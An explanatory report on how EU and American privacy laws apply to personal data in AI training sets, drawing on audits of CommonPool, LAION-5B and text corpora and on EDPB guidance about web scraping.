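# Personal data in AI training sets under the GDPR, California law and image-privacy claims

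## What personal data is and which laws protect it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their models on very large collections of text and images. They copy most of this material from the web, and some add what people type or upload into the developers' own services. Much of it is about identifiable people, including names in news stories, faces in photographs, addresses on old CVs and forum posts about an illness. The data protection and privacy laws that matter most for AI training are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and a few American state laws on biometrics (body measurements such as face scans). Legislators passed all of them before chatbots and image generators came into wide use.

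### How developers make a training set

Most large training sets begin with a crawl, in which a program called a crawler visits web pages, saves a copy of each and follows the links to more pages. This automated copying is called web scraping. Many dataset makers don't run their own crawl, because the non-profit Common Crawl has for years published archives of the web that anyone can download.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the later steps for DataComp CommonPool, a widely used dataset that researchers released in 2023 for training models that connect images with text. The researchers extracted the web address of every image in Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022, along with the short description that site owners attach for people who cannot see the image. They removed duplicates and downloaded 16.8 billion images. Software then discarded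 sexual and offensive material, and a face detector marked faces so that the researchers could blur them. After they removed duplicates again, 12.8 billion pairs of image and caption remained. Makers of text datasets work in much the same way, except that they extract the words of each page.

CommonPool is a table of image links and captions that doesn't include the images. Anyone who wants them runs a script that downloads each one from its original site, so each user scrapes the web again. When Hong and colleagues did this in April 2025 for a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, but the table still contained the captions for the missing images.

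In the last step, a developer trains a model on the dataset. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts the examples well. The developer can then release the model or build a product on it.

Several people and organisations handle a picture used in AI training. Someone, not necessarily the person pictured, uploads it. A website hosts it, Common Crawl archives it, a curator selects it for a dataset, and a platform distributes the dataset (for CommonPool, this is Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets). A developer trains a model on it, and customers use the model. One company may fill several of these roles. When each role belongs to a different party, each can easily shift responsibility to another. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier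 image dataset built in a similar way, and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's makers replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

### Personal data, personal information and PII

The GDPR protects personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company, and the GDPR does not cover the dead. The person whom the information concerns is called the data subject. The information need not include a name if a number, a location, an online identifier or some physical or social trait leads, directly or indirectly, to one individual. For example, a sentence about the only midwife on a small island is personal data because her neighbours know who she is. The information need not be secret either, so a line in a newspaper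 counts as much as a line in a medical file.

The CCPA uses the term "personal information". The California Attorney General's guidance page *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, updated in August 2026, describes it as information that identifies, relates to, or could reasonably be linked with a California resident or their household, including conclusions that a business draws about someone's preferences or character. This resembles the GDPR's "personal data" but is a little wider because it covers households. The main difference is that the CCPA excludes much "publicly available" information, such as government records and many things that people have made public themselves.

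Personally identifiable information, or PII, is an engineers' term for names, telephone numbers, addresses, card numbers and other details that point to a person. In practice it often means whatever a detection program can find. Hong and colleagues ran one such program, Microsoft's Presidio, on their sample of CommonPool. Presidio looks for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a credit card, and for words that behave like names. It flagged about 1.3 million names in the captions and 3.3 million in text inside the images. Many of its detections were wrong; for instance, it flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers. It also misses personal details that follow no pattern, so it would miss the midwife. A developer can therefore remove all the PII that a filter finds and still have a dataset full of personal data.

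A CV shows how much the terms differ. Suppose an engineer uploads one to SlideShare, a site for sharing slides and documents, and a crawler copies it as an image. Such cases are fairly common. Hong and colleagues matched 168 CVs in their sample to real people with an online presence, and 27 of those images came from SlideShare's servers.

- For someone running a PII filter, the CV contains a name, an email address, a telephone number and perhaps a street address. The filter finds them only if other software has first read the text out of the image.
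- Under the GDPR the whole CV is personal data, including the job history, the photograph and the year of graduation. If the engineer mentions a religion or a disability, stricter rules apply to that part. The CV may also hold personal data about others. Hong and colleagues came across referees' contact details, a father's name and children's dates of birth.
- Under the CCPA, supposing that the engineer lives in California, the CV would be personal information but for one fact: the engineer put it on an open website. A business that has good reason to believe this can treat the CV as publicly available, and it then falls outside the Act. Had the engineer shared it only with chosen viewers, it would have remained personal information.

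### The GDPR

The GDPR has applied in all EU countries since May 2018, and it also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. National regulators, known as data protection authorities, enforce it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) plays an especially large role in AI cases because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. The authorities agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

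The GDPR also applies to some companies outside the EU. Under Article 3, a company with an establishment in the EU must follow the GDPR for all processing connected with that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. A company without one must follow it for processing related to offering goods or services to people in the EU, paid or free, or to monitoring their behaviour there. For example, an American firm that offers a free chatbot to people in France must follow the GDPR for the processing related to that offer. For these companies, the law depends on where the data subjects are, regardless of their nationality. The GDPR has no minimum company size, but it exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household reasons.

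The GDPR defines "processing" broadly, to include collecting, storing, altering, combining, consulting and erasing data. A developer that scrapes pages, filters them and trains on them is therefore processing personal data at each step if the pages contain any. The organisation that decides why and how data is processed is the controller, and it is responsible for compliance. A company that handles data only on a controller's behalf, such as a cloud provider storing files for a client, is a processor and has fewer duties. A developer that trains a model on a ready-made dataset is a controller for that training, even if someone else did the crawling, because it decides why and how to use the data. If several controllers are responsible for the same harmful processing, an injured person can claim the entire damage from any one of them.

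Article 5 lists the principles that a controller must observe and be able to prove that it observed. Three of them bear directly on training sets:

- **Purpose limitation.** A controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not go on to use it in a way incompatible with them. Before reusing data for something new without consent or a specific law to permit it, the controller has to consider how close the new purpose is to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, what the reuse could do to people, and what safeguards exist. Scientific research and statistics receive gentler treatment, subject to safeguards.
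- **Data minimisation.** The data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A developer has to consider how much of the personal data in a crawl the training needs.
- **Accuracy.** The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay. A scraped page may give someone a false criminal record, or a job they left ten years ago.

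Processing also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: the data subject's consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. None ranks above the others. Developers who scrape the web have no contact with the people whose data they copy and can hardly ask them for consent, so discussion of AI training focuses mostly on legitimate interests. This basis permits processing without consent if it is necessary for a lawful and real interest and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

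Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify a particular person. Exceptions apply, for example, when data subjects have given explicit consent or have plainly made the information public themselves.

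GDPR fines come in two tiers. For breaches of the principles, the rules on legal bases, Article 9 or people's individual rights, an authority can impose up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of more administrative duties, such as record-keeping and security, the maximum is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. In both tiers the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of up to €2 billion in the upper tier. People can also complain to an authority, take the controller to court and claim compensation for financial or other harm, and non-profit bodies can do this for them.

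The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. Negotiators had not finished in December 2026, so the rules above remain the law. *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Commission's changes marked up against the current wording.

### The American laws

California's legislature passed the CCPA in 2018 and voters strengthened it in 2020. It binds for-profit companies that do business in California and meet one of three tests: high revenue, dealings in the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households, or half of their income from selling such information. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) treat government bodies and many non-profits as outside its scope, so a university that compiles a dataset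 may have no duties under the Act while a large company that trains on it does. Residents can ask a business what it holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, stop its sale, and limit the use of sensitive details. A business does not need a legal basis to collect data, but it must give notice, and residents may then object to certain uses. The law firm Orrick (2024) reported that the revenue test rose from $25 million to $26.625 million on 1 January 2025 under the state's two-yearly inflation adjustment, though the attorney general's page still showed the old figure in August 2026. The same adjustment raised the fines to $2,663 for an ordinary violation and $7,988 for a more serious one, such as one involving children's data. Only the attorney general and the agency can enforce most of the Act. Individuals may sue over certain data breaches for their actual loss or for between $107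 and $799 per incident, according to *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025).

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) is much narrower and much easier to sue under. It protects biometric identifiers, which are fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. Photographs do not count. Before a private organisation collects an identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. Anyone harmed by a violation, in the Act's sense, can sue for $1,000 if the organisation was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for actual damages if they are greater, plus legal fees. Since August 2024, a person can recover only once when the same organisation repeatedly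 collects the same identifier by the same method.

Texas protects nearly the same identifiers in its *Business and Commerce Code*. Anyone who captures one for a commercial purpose must first inform the person and get consent, which need not be in writing. Under amendments in force since 1 January 2026, a picture on the internet does not by itself amount to consent unless the person in it made it public. The amendments also exempt the training of AI models, unless the system is used to identify specific individuals. If a company captures identifiers for training and later puts them to another commercial use, the duties and penalties apply. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them.

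The table shows the law as of December 2026. Illinois and Texas each have further exemptions, for example for some data that financial institutions hold.

| | GDPR | CCPA | Illinois BIPA | Texas biometric law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Organisations of any size with an EU establishment, or that offer services to people in the EU or monitor them there | For-profit businesses active in California above a threshold | Private organisations and individuals, but not state or local government | Anyone who captures biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose |
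| **Does public data count?** | Yes | Mostly not | No general exception for public material, but photographs are not identifiers | Yes; an online picture is not consent unless its subject made it public |
| **Is consent necessary?** | Not always: it is one of six legal bases. Special category data needs explicit consent or another exception | Generally not; residents can opt out of sale | Yes, in writing and in advance | Yes, in advance, but most AI training is exempt |
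| **Who can sue?** | Any person affected, or a non-profit for them; authorities impose fines | Individuals for certain data breaches only; otherwise the state | Any person aggrieved | The attorney general |
| **Maximum penalty** | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $7,988 per violation; $799 per person per breach, or actual loss | $5,000 per violation, or actual damage if greater | $25,000 per violation |

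### Memorisation

A developer that deletes its training set may still have some of the data. A model does not store the whole set, but it can retain particular examples closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Getting such data back out, by querying the model or examining its weights, is called extraction. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered personal details from ChatGPT and more than a thousand training images from image generators. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted at the DPC's request, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract that data or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Otherwise, the GDPR can continue to apply to the model after training.

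## Finding personal data in a training set

A training set with billions of captions is too large to read in full, so auditors draw a random sample, run software that flags likely personal data, check what it flagged, and scale the confirmed count up to the full dataset. The June 2025 audit of CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion captions, is a useful example because Hong and colleagues published the count at each stage.

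### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues studied the smallest official version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% sample containing 12.8 million pairs. They used the download script's default settings, so they received what an ordinary user would.

Much of the personal data in an image dataset is text inside pictures, such as scanned forms and screenshots. Searching that text requires optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of words into text. The researchers transcribed 100 images by hand and used them to test four free OCR programs. The best, PaddleOCR, recovered 68% of the words and the worst only 8%, so even with the best program, about a third of the text was lost before the search for personal data began. They then ran Presidio on the captions and the recovered text, added keyword searches, and checked the flagged items by hand.

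To find CVs, the researchers searched the recovered text for words such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", and dropped anything with filler like "lorem ipsum". That left 3,770 entries, and 3,634 of the images were still online. The researchers then removed images that weren't legible CVs or clearly belonged to invented people, which left 805. Because a convincing CV can still be fake, they counted one only if they found a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar web page under the same name that shared at least three details with it, such as a job title, a city or a university. This left 168.

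The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 CVs in it suggest about 168,000 in the whole dataset. Another random sample would have given a slightly different number. A count of rare items typically varies by about its own square root, here 13, and a standard 95% range extends about twice that far either way. Hong and colleagues estimated several quantities from the same sample, so they widened each range to about two and a half times the square root either way. For CVs, this gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000 in CommonPool.

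That range reflects only sampling error. It does not account for CVs that the OCR misread, that were in languages the keywords did not cover, or that belonged to people with no public profile. The 637 CVs that failed the last check were not necessarily fake, and if most of them belonged to real people, the full dataset would hold several hundred thousand more. However, the estimate could overstate the number of people because it counts images, and 20 of the 168 CVs appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

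The addresses on the CVs also show which laws are relevant. Most of the 168 people gave addresses in India or the United States, but a substantial number gave EU addresses. The American addresses were in 15 states, including California, Illinois and Texas.

### Identity documents, children and locations

Hong and colleagues report some of their findings as individual cases, without an estimate for the full dataset. They found credit cards with the full number and security code visible, driving licences, passports, birth certificates (mostly of celebrities) and American social security numbers. One social security number was in a military document that a social media account in the holder's name had posted. The copy in CommonPool came from a different image host, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

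What auditors find when they search for children's data depends heavily on where they look. Keyword searches found children's birth certificates, a child's passport, and a photograph of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such images often came from news articles and blogs, where a parent may have agreed to the article. About 500 sites that a commercial service classed as safe for children supplied some 13,000 entries, but these mainly showed toys and cartoons. Sites certified under American rules on children's online privacy supplied 315 entries, 14 of them with a child's face. Hong and colleagues scale the 315 up to between 272,000 and 358,000, but that estimate covers all entries from the certified sites, most of which don't show a child.

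Image files can also contain personal data that isn't visible in the picture. Cameras and phones store Exif data in the file, which may include the time, the owner's name and the location. CommonPool's script extracts this data from every image it downloads, and a filter that reads only captions would miss it. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location field. The researchers examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with coordinates also gave a full name. At the 28.6% rate, the sample contains roughly 29,000 images with exact coordinates, and the full dataset about 29 million.

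The audit also tested whether the script follows websites' crawling restrictions. The script skips images that a site has tagged "do not crawl", and about 51,000 images failed to download for this reason. But it ignores robots.txt, the file in which a site sets crawling rules for all its pages, and which Hong and colleagues describe as not legally enforceable. A site owner who has blocked crawlers in robots.txt must therefore also tag every image to keep the script from downloading them. Common Crawl does follow robots.txt, but the archives behind CommonPool end in 2022, and many sites only began to restrict AI crawlers in 2023.

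### Why detectors fail in both directions

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the personal data in the set that it flags. Developers can usually raise one only by lowering the other. A detector that flags every ten-digit number will catch nearly all American phone numbers, but it will also flag many part numbers.

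Detectors raise false alarms because harmless text often looks like personal data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, give the example of 2147483647, the largest value of a common data type in programming. It has ten digits and begins with 214, a Dallas area code, so a detector can take it for a phone number. Presidio mistook mathematical notation for identifiers when *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested it on transcripts of maths lessons. It found 75% of the real identifiers, but only 25% of its flags were right.

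Detectors also miss many items. In the tests of *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, 2% of partial mentions and 7% of deliberately disguised items. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77% of the most sensitive items. *PIIBench* (2026), which combines test data from several sources, gave Presidio a precision of 15% and a recall of 13%, still the best combined score of the systems compared. To score in that test, a detector must mark exactly the right words and name the right type, though a slightly misplaced flag might be good enough for removing data. Even so, Presidio found none of the test's 23 credit card numbers, although it has a rule for them.

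Newer detectors are better, but the improvement is uneven. OpenAI has released a small detector called privacy-filter. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured its precision at 62% and its recall at 63% on 100 invented examples. Dates caused the most false alarms, and the model most often missed addresses outside the English-speaking world. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compared several recent detectors after setting each to the same false-alarm rate, 0.25%. On one set of credit card numbers, the paper's own model found 99% and the weakest rival 71%. But if that false-alarm rate held across a web-scale dataset of 12.8 billion captions, it would produce 32 million false alarms, far too many to check by hand.

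Speed is another limit. Subramani and colleagues consider even Presidio too slow for a whole training corpus. Many curators use simple search patterns, which are fast but find little beyond email addresses, phone numbers and the like.

### Faces that the blurring missed

CommonPool's makers marked the faces in its images with SCRFD, a free face detector (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023, *DataComp*). The download script blurs the marked areas by default, but users can turn this off, which leaves them with unblurred images and a list of where the faces are.

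The makers compared SCRFD with Amazon's commercial service Rekognition on 3,293 random images. They counted an image as a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it. The image counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

| | SCRFD | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Images with a clearly visible face** | 528 | 528 |
| **All faces found** | 478 | 495 |
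| **At least one face missed** | 50 | 33 |
| **False alarms** | 152 | 80 |
| **Recall** | 90.53% | 93.75% |
| **Precision** | 75.87% | 86.09% |

At a recall of 90.53%, the detector misses 9.47% of cases. In a dataset of a billion faces, that rate would leave 94.7 million unblurred. With Rekognition the number would be 62.5 million. These figures are only illustrative, because the makers scored whole images rather than individual faces.

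To measure the misses directly, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images from their sample and looked at the 1,445 in which it found a face and SCRFD found none. In 854 of these the face was a real person's, in 357 it was a drawing, and in 234 it was not a face at all. So 0.85% of the images showed a real face that the script would not blur. In the full dataset, that would be between 100 million and 119 million images, each of which may show several people. This is a minimum, since it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. The makers' own test suggests a higher number, since 50 images in 3,293 is 1.5%, or about 190 million images in the full dataset, though a count of 50 gives only a rough estimate.

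Most of the missed faces were small, under 400 pixels (about 20 by 20), and many would be hard to recognise from the face alone. But the caption or the rest of the picture can identify the person, even if the face is blurred. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 155 with a location, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. In another part of the audit, Hong and colleagues found 142 entries that linked a full name to the person's religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. All but three showed a face, but SCRFD had marked a face in only 119.

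Gadre and colleagues also found that blurring faces made little difference to the performance of models trained to match images with text. A developer of such a model would therefore struggle to argue, under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, that it needs recognisable faces. Gadre and colleagues warn that blurring may do more harm to models that generate pictures of people.

### What people found in LAION-5B

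LAION-5B, which a German non-profit released in 2022, is the best-known image dataset of this kind. It has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, overlaps substantially with CommonPool, and supplied training data for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its makers, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), acknowledge in *LAION-5B* that the dataset can link to personal data, including photographs of faces and medical images. They suggest that people use LAION's search tool to look for their own pictures and then ask the hosting websites to remove them.

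In September 2022 an artist who goes by Lapine found photographs of herself, taken after medical procedures, in a LAION dataset. When she complained, she was told that the hosting website was responsible. According to Biometric Update, the consent form she had signed allowed the photographs only in her medical record, and the surgeon who took them had died in 2018. Nobody has explained how they reached the web. AI Incident Database's *Incident 465* records that the news site Ars Technica confirmed her find and reported thousands of similar patient photographs. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* notes that anyone could find pictures of patients by searching for the name of a disease.

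In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University researchers had found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs that leaves out the links the researchers had identified. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) notes that LAION stressed the limits of automated filtering. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the original dataset also linked to ordinary photographs of Brazilian children. LAION said it would help. The head of Common Crawl had earlier told the Associated Press that LAION was responsible for filtering what it took from Common Crawl.

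Most of these finds came from people looking for something specific. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for pregnancy ultrasounds in the smaller LAION-400M. They used a model that places images and sentences with similar meanings close together, and looked for images near 100 descriptions and 22 sample scans. They also trained classifiers on ultrasounds and on lookalikes from the web. The search found 833 pregnancy ultrasounds, about two for every million images. OCR and a name detector then found names, locations, dates and phone numbers on them. The method can find scans without text, which a PII filter would miss, but auditors have to decide in advance what kind of picture to look for.

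### Text datasets and newer filters

Subramani and colleagues audited the Pile, an open text dataset of 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wrote search patterns for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and North American phone numbers, with extra rules to exclude part numbers and obvious placeholders. They then checked a sample of the results by hand and reduced the totals to account for false matches. They estimated that about 12.6 million of 16.4 million apparent email addresses were real, but only about 278,000 of 1.28 million apparent phone numbers. They checked only what the patterns had flagged, so they couldn't estimate how many items the patterns missed.

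Facts about health or crime are harder to find than email addresses. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) describes a search for the categories of data that Japanese law protects most strictly, including medical history, disability, criminal records and having been the victim of a crime. The researchers started with 2.61 million Japanese web texts from Common Crawl and kept the 1.06 million in which software had found a person's name. Two small language models then classified each text. One flagged 9,220 texts and the other 72,262, but in hand checks of 100 results from each, only 32% and 11% were correct. The researchers kept the 2,373 texts that both models had flagged, the second with high confidence, and gave them to a larger model, which confirmed 1,216.

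The true number of sensitive texts is almost certainly much higher. If 11% of the second model's 72,262 flags were correct, that model alone found nearly 8,000 sensitive texts, so the stricter test discarded most of them. The stricter test suits researchers who want clean examples for training a detector, but it would be a poor way to remove sensitive data from a dataset.

Dataset makers have used even narrower filters. Minamoto and colleagues report that the makers of Common Corpus ran Presidio with extra patterns and replaced what it found, while Dolma's makers used only search patterns, for speed. The newer Dolma 3 uses a language model that can also remove sensitive facts linked to a person, but only on some of its data, such as PDF documents. FineWeb-2, a collection of 5 billion web documents in over 1,000 languages, masks email addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026), which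 describes a language model project that used FineWeb-2 data in five languages, notes that names and phone numbers may remain.

### What an audit can establish in law

The GDPR has no minimum amount of personal data, so a single confirmed item is enough to show that a dataset contains some. The CVs alone show this for CommonPool. Partial filtering doesn't change this, and Hong and colleagues conclude that anyone subject to the GDPR must treat the blurred dataset as personal data. The estimates help answer questions such as how many people the processing affects, how sensitive the data is and whether a safeguard works. A controller needs these answers when it weighs its legitimate interests against people's rights, and when it prepares the impact assessment that Article 35 requires for high-risk processing.

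An audit by sampling can't show that a dataset is free of personal data. Suppose Hong and colleagues had checked their sample of CommonPool perfectly and found no passports. By a standard statistical rule, the full dataset could still plausibly contain up to about three divided by the sampled fraction. For a sample of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 passports. Real searches also miss some items, so the true limit would be higher.

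A picture also does not usually show who published it or for whom. The GDPR's exception for special category data that people have plainly made public depends on this information, as does the CCPA's exclusion of publicly available information. One website supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million entries. By April 2025 it asked visitors to log in, but Hong and colleagues could not tell whether it required a login when the images were collected.

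An audit also describes one copy of a dataset at one time. Someone who downloaded CommonPool in 2023 received images that had disappeared by 2025, so the audit doesn't show exactly what any particular company holds. Finding out what a model memorised takes separate tests on the model. Auditors handle personal data themselves. Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server and changed details in the examples they published, while Minamoto and colleagues relied on an exemption in Japanese law for academic research.

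Outsiders can audit only the datasets they can obtain, and developers now disclose less about theirs. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but described the data for a 2024 version only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public material. An audit of CommonPool is at most indirect evidence about such a model. If a dataset is closed, the developer must audit it or a regulator must demand access. A developer subject to the GDPR has a reason to audit without being asked, because it must be able to prove that it limited personal data to what was necessary, which is hard to do without knowing what its dataset contains.

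## Scraping the web for training data under the GDPR

Any large crawl of the web collects personal data, so a developer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 before starting. Private developers nearly always choose legitimate interest. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 explains how regulators should assess that choice, and its later *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover scraping in particular. The EDPB published the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took public comments until 30 October, so the final wording may differ. Neither document binds a court, but the national authorities make up the EDPB, so both indicate what an investigator will ask for.

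The draft guidelines cover private organisations that scrape to build generative AI, hire another company to do so, or reuse a dataset that someone else scraped. Responsibility depends on who made the decisions. A hired scraper that follows the developer's documented instructions is a processor. A scraper that built a dataset for its own reasons is not, in principle, responsible for a developer's later reuse of it. Two companies that choose the sources together are jointly responsible, even if one only crawls and the other only trains. The draft does not cover data brokers that scrape and supply datasets without intending to train models themselves. Common Crawl seems to be one of these, although the GDPR's general rules still apply to any broker within its scope.

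### Why developers do not ask for consent

Consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, and people must be free to refuse or withdraw it. A developer can rarely ask scraped people for consent, because many pages give no contact details and the author of a page is often not the person it describes. A blogger who posts about a wedding, for example, cannot consent to scraping on behalf of the guests in the photographs. Tracing everyone would require the developer to collect far more data about them than the training needs. For these reasons, the EDPB thinks consent will rarely be available for scraping.

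Posting on an open page is not consent to any particular later use, and some people don't know that their details are online at all. For the same reason, the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent. The other legal bases also fit badly, because the developer has no contract with the people in the pages and no law obliges it to train a model.

A developer can rely on legitimate interest without contacting anyone, but only if the interest is legitimate, the developer needs the personal data for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it. The developer should write down its assessment of these three conditions before it starts scraping. People also have a right to object when a developer relies on this basis.

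### A lawful and specific interest

An interest counts as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time of processing. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB gives three examples that could qualify: a chatbot that assists users, a system that detects fraud, and better detection of threats to a computer network. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis federation that had passed its members' data to sponsors, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it does not break the law. The EDPB's examples of unlawful interests include practices that the EU's AI Act bans and uses that infringe copyright.

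Being specific is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know what customers will do with it. The EDPB accepts this in the draft guidelines and recommends that the developer describe the objective instead, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific and whether the model is for internal or outside use. Opinion 28/2024 adds the type of model and its expected functions. "Improving our AI" would therefore be too vague, but "Developing a text model that answers questions and drafts letters in German, for sale by subscription" would probably be enough. A developer that drafts carefully will rarely fail this part of the test.

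### Necessity

Processing is necessary if it serves the purpose and no equally effective method would intrude less on people. Under Opinion 28/2024, processing personal data is not necessary if the developer could reach its goal with a model that involves none. The EDPB adds in its draft guidelines that it may be crucial to narrow the collection instead of scraping a wide part of the internet. It also suggests replacing names with placeholders or using synthetic data (artificial examples that software generates).

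The necessity test depends heavily on how literally one takes "equally effective". A developer can nearly always argue that a wider crawl produces a slightly better model, and if any loss of quality rules out an alternative, the test excludes almost nothing. The EDPB cites a stricter view in a footnote to its opinion. Advising the Court of Justice in 2008 on a German register of foreign residents, Advocate General Poiares Maduro wrote that an alternative need only "perform adequately". The EDPB itself uses the standard that is easier for controllers, and developers can rely on that for now, but it also asks regulators to check whether the amount of personal data is proportionate.

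Experiments like DataComp's test of blurred faces can settle some of these arguments. A developer can train two small models, one on the full dataset and one on a copy without any telephone numbers or social network pages, and compare their performance. An assessment that reports such a result is much stronger than one that only asserts that the model needs all the data.

The principle of data minimisation points the same way. It does not forbid very large training sets, but the EDPB wants the developer to decide what it needs before it scrapes. The draft distinguishes targeted scraping, which follows set criteria such as one language or one group of sites, from untargeted scraping, in which a crawler follows every link it finds and the developer may know little about what comes back. The main measures are these:

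- **Before the crawl:** consider synthetic data, set precise criteria, and make an inventory of the data. Filter out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions and locations where they can be separated. Leave out sites that by their nature hold such data, for example social networks used mainly by minors, and sites that clearly refuse scraping.
- **During and after it:** remove items with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and anonymise the rest or replace real data with synthetic data where that is feasible.

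To help meet the GDPR's accuracy principle, developers should prefer official or well-maintained sources to old aggregators, record the date they scraped each page, and spot-check samples for errors.

Practitioners have called the draft's demands unworkable, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, has asked for stricter rules. The draft partly supports the practitioners, because the EDPB concedes that a scraper may struggle to determine whose data a dataset contains and often cannot tell whether a page holds sensitive facts until it has copied the page. But the EDPB does not accept that difficulty as an excuse, since the GDPR requires the controller to prove its compliance. Much of the list is workable for whole websites, because a developer can block a patients' forum or a children's network by its address. Judging individual pages in advance is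 much less realistic, and filters that run after the crawl miss a great deal, as the tests of PII detectors show.

### Balancing and what people expect

In the balancing test, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data, including their interest in controlling what happens to their data. The EDPB also describes a "chilling effect", in which people who feel watched may write less freely, particularly if a model with web search could reveal who is behind an anonymous account. The possibility of deepfakes (fabricated pictures, video or speech of real people) adds to the risk.

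The developer then has to estimate the impact on the people whose data it scrapes. Location data, financial data and data about children weigh more heavily than a job title. Scale also matters, because an indiscriminate crawl reaches huge numbers of people and pages published over many years, and one person's data is hard to remove from a trained model. Authorities in several countries acted against Clearview AI, a company that scraped images of faces to sell a facial search engine, and rejected its claim to a legitimate interest.

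People's reasonable expectations are often the deciding point. A privacy notice does not by itself create an expectation, and the EDPB does not accept that people now expect every kind of reuse just because generative AI is well known. It considers the kind of website, whether the person was a child or a public figure, the person's relationship with the scraper, and how public the post was. Its rule of thumb is that people who make their own information visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it, which does not cover people whose details somebody else posted.

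#### The legal force of robots.txt

A robots.txt file is a request to crawlers, and ignoring it does not in itself violate the GDPR. Under the draft guidelines, however, developers should, as part of data minimisation, exclude sites that clearly refuse scraping through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out robots). Under the same guidelines, a refusal makes it less likely that people expected the scraping, while the absence of a robots.txt file proves nothing about consent and does not count in favour of scraping.

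Two of the EDPB's examples show how a platform's rules on scraping affect what its users can reasonably expect. Users can reasonably expect AI developers to take their data from an open platform that has no ban on scraping and tells them it may happen. They cannot reasonably expect this on a platform that blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI training on users' data. It matters that both platforms inform their users, because the draft ties the effect of a restriction to people who know about it, and few visitors open a robots.txt file. Website owners also write these files, and the people described on a site have no say in them. An owner who wants traffic may allow crawlers that those people would have refused.

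Older archives still hold pages from sites that have since blocked AI crawlers, and the draft has no specific rule for these pages. A cautious developer would check each site's current crawler rules before training and drop the sites that now refuse, because its own processing takes place after the block.

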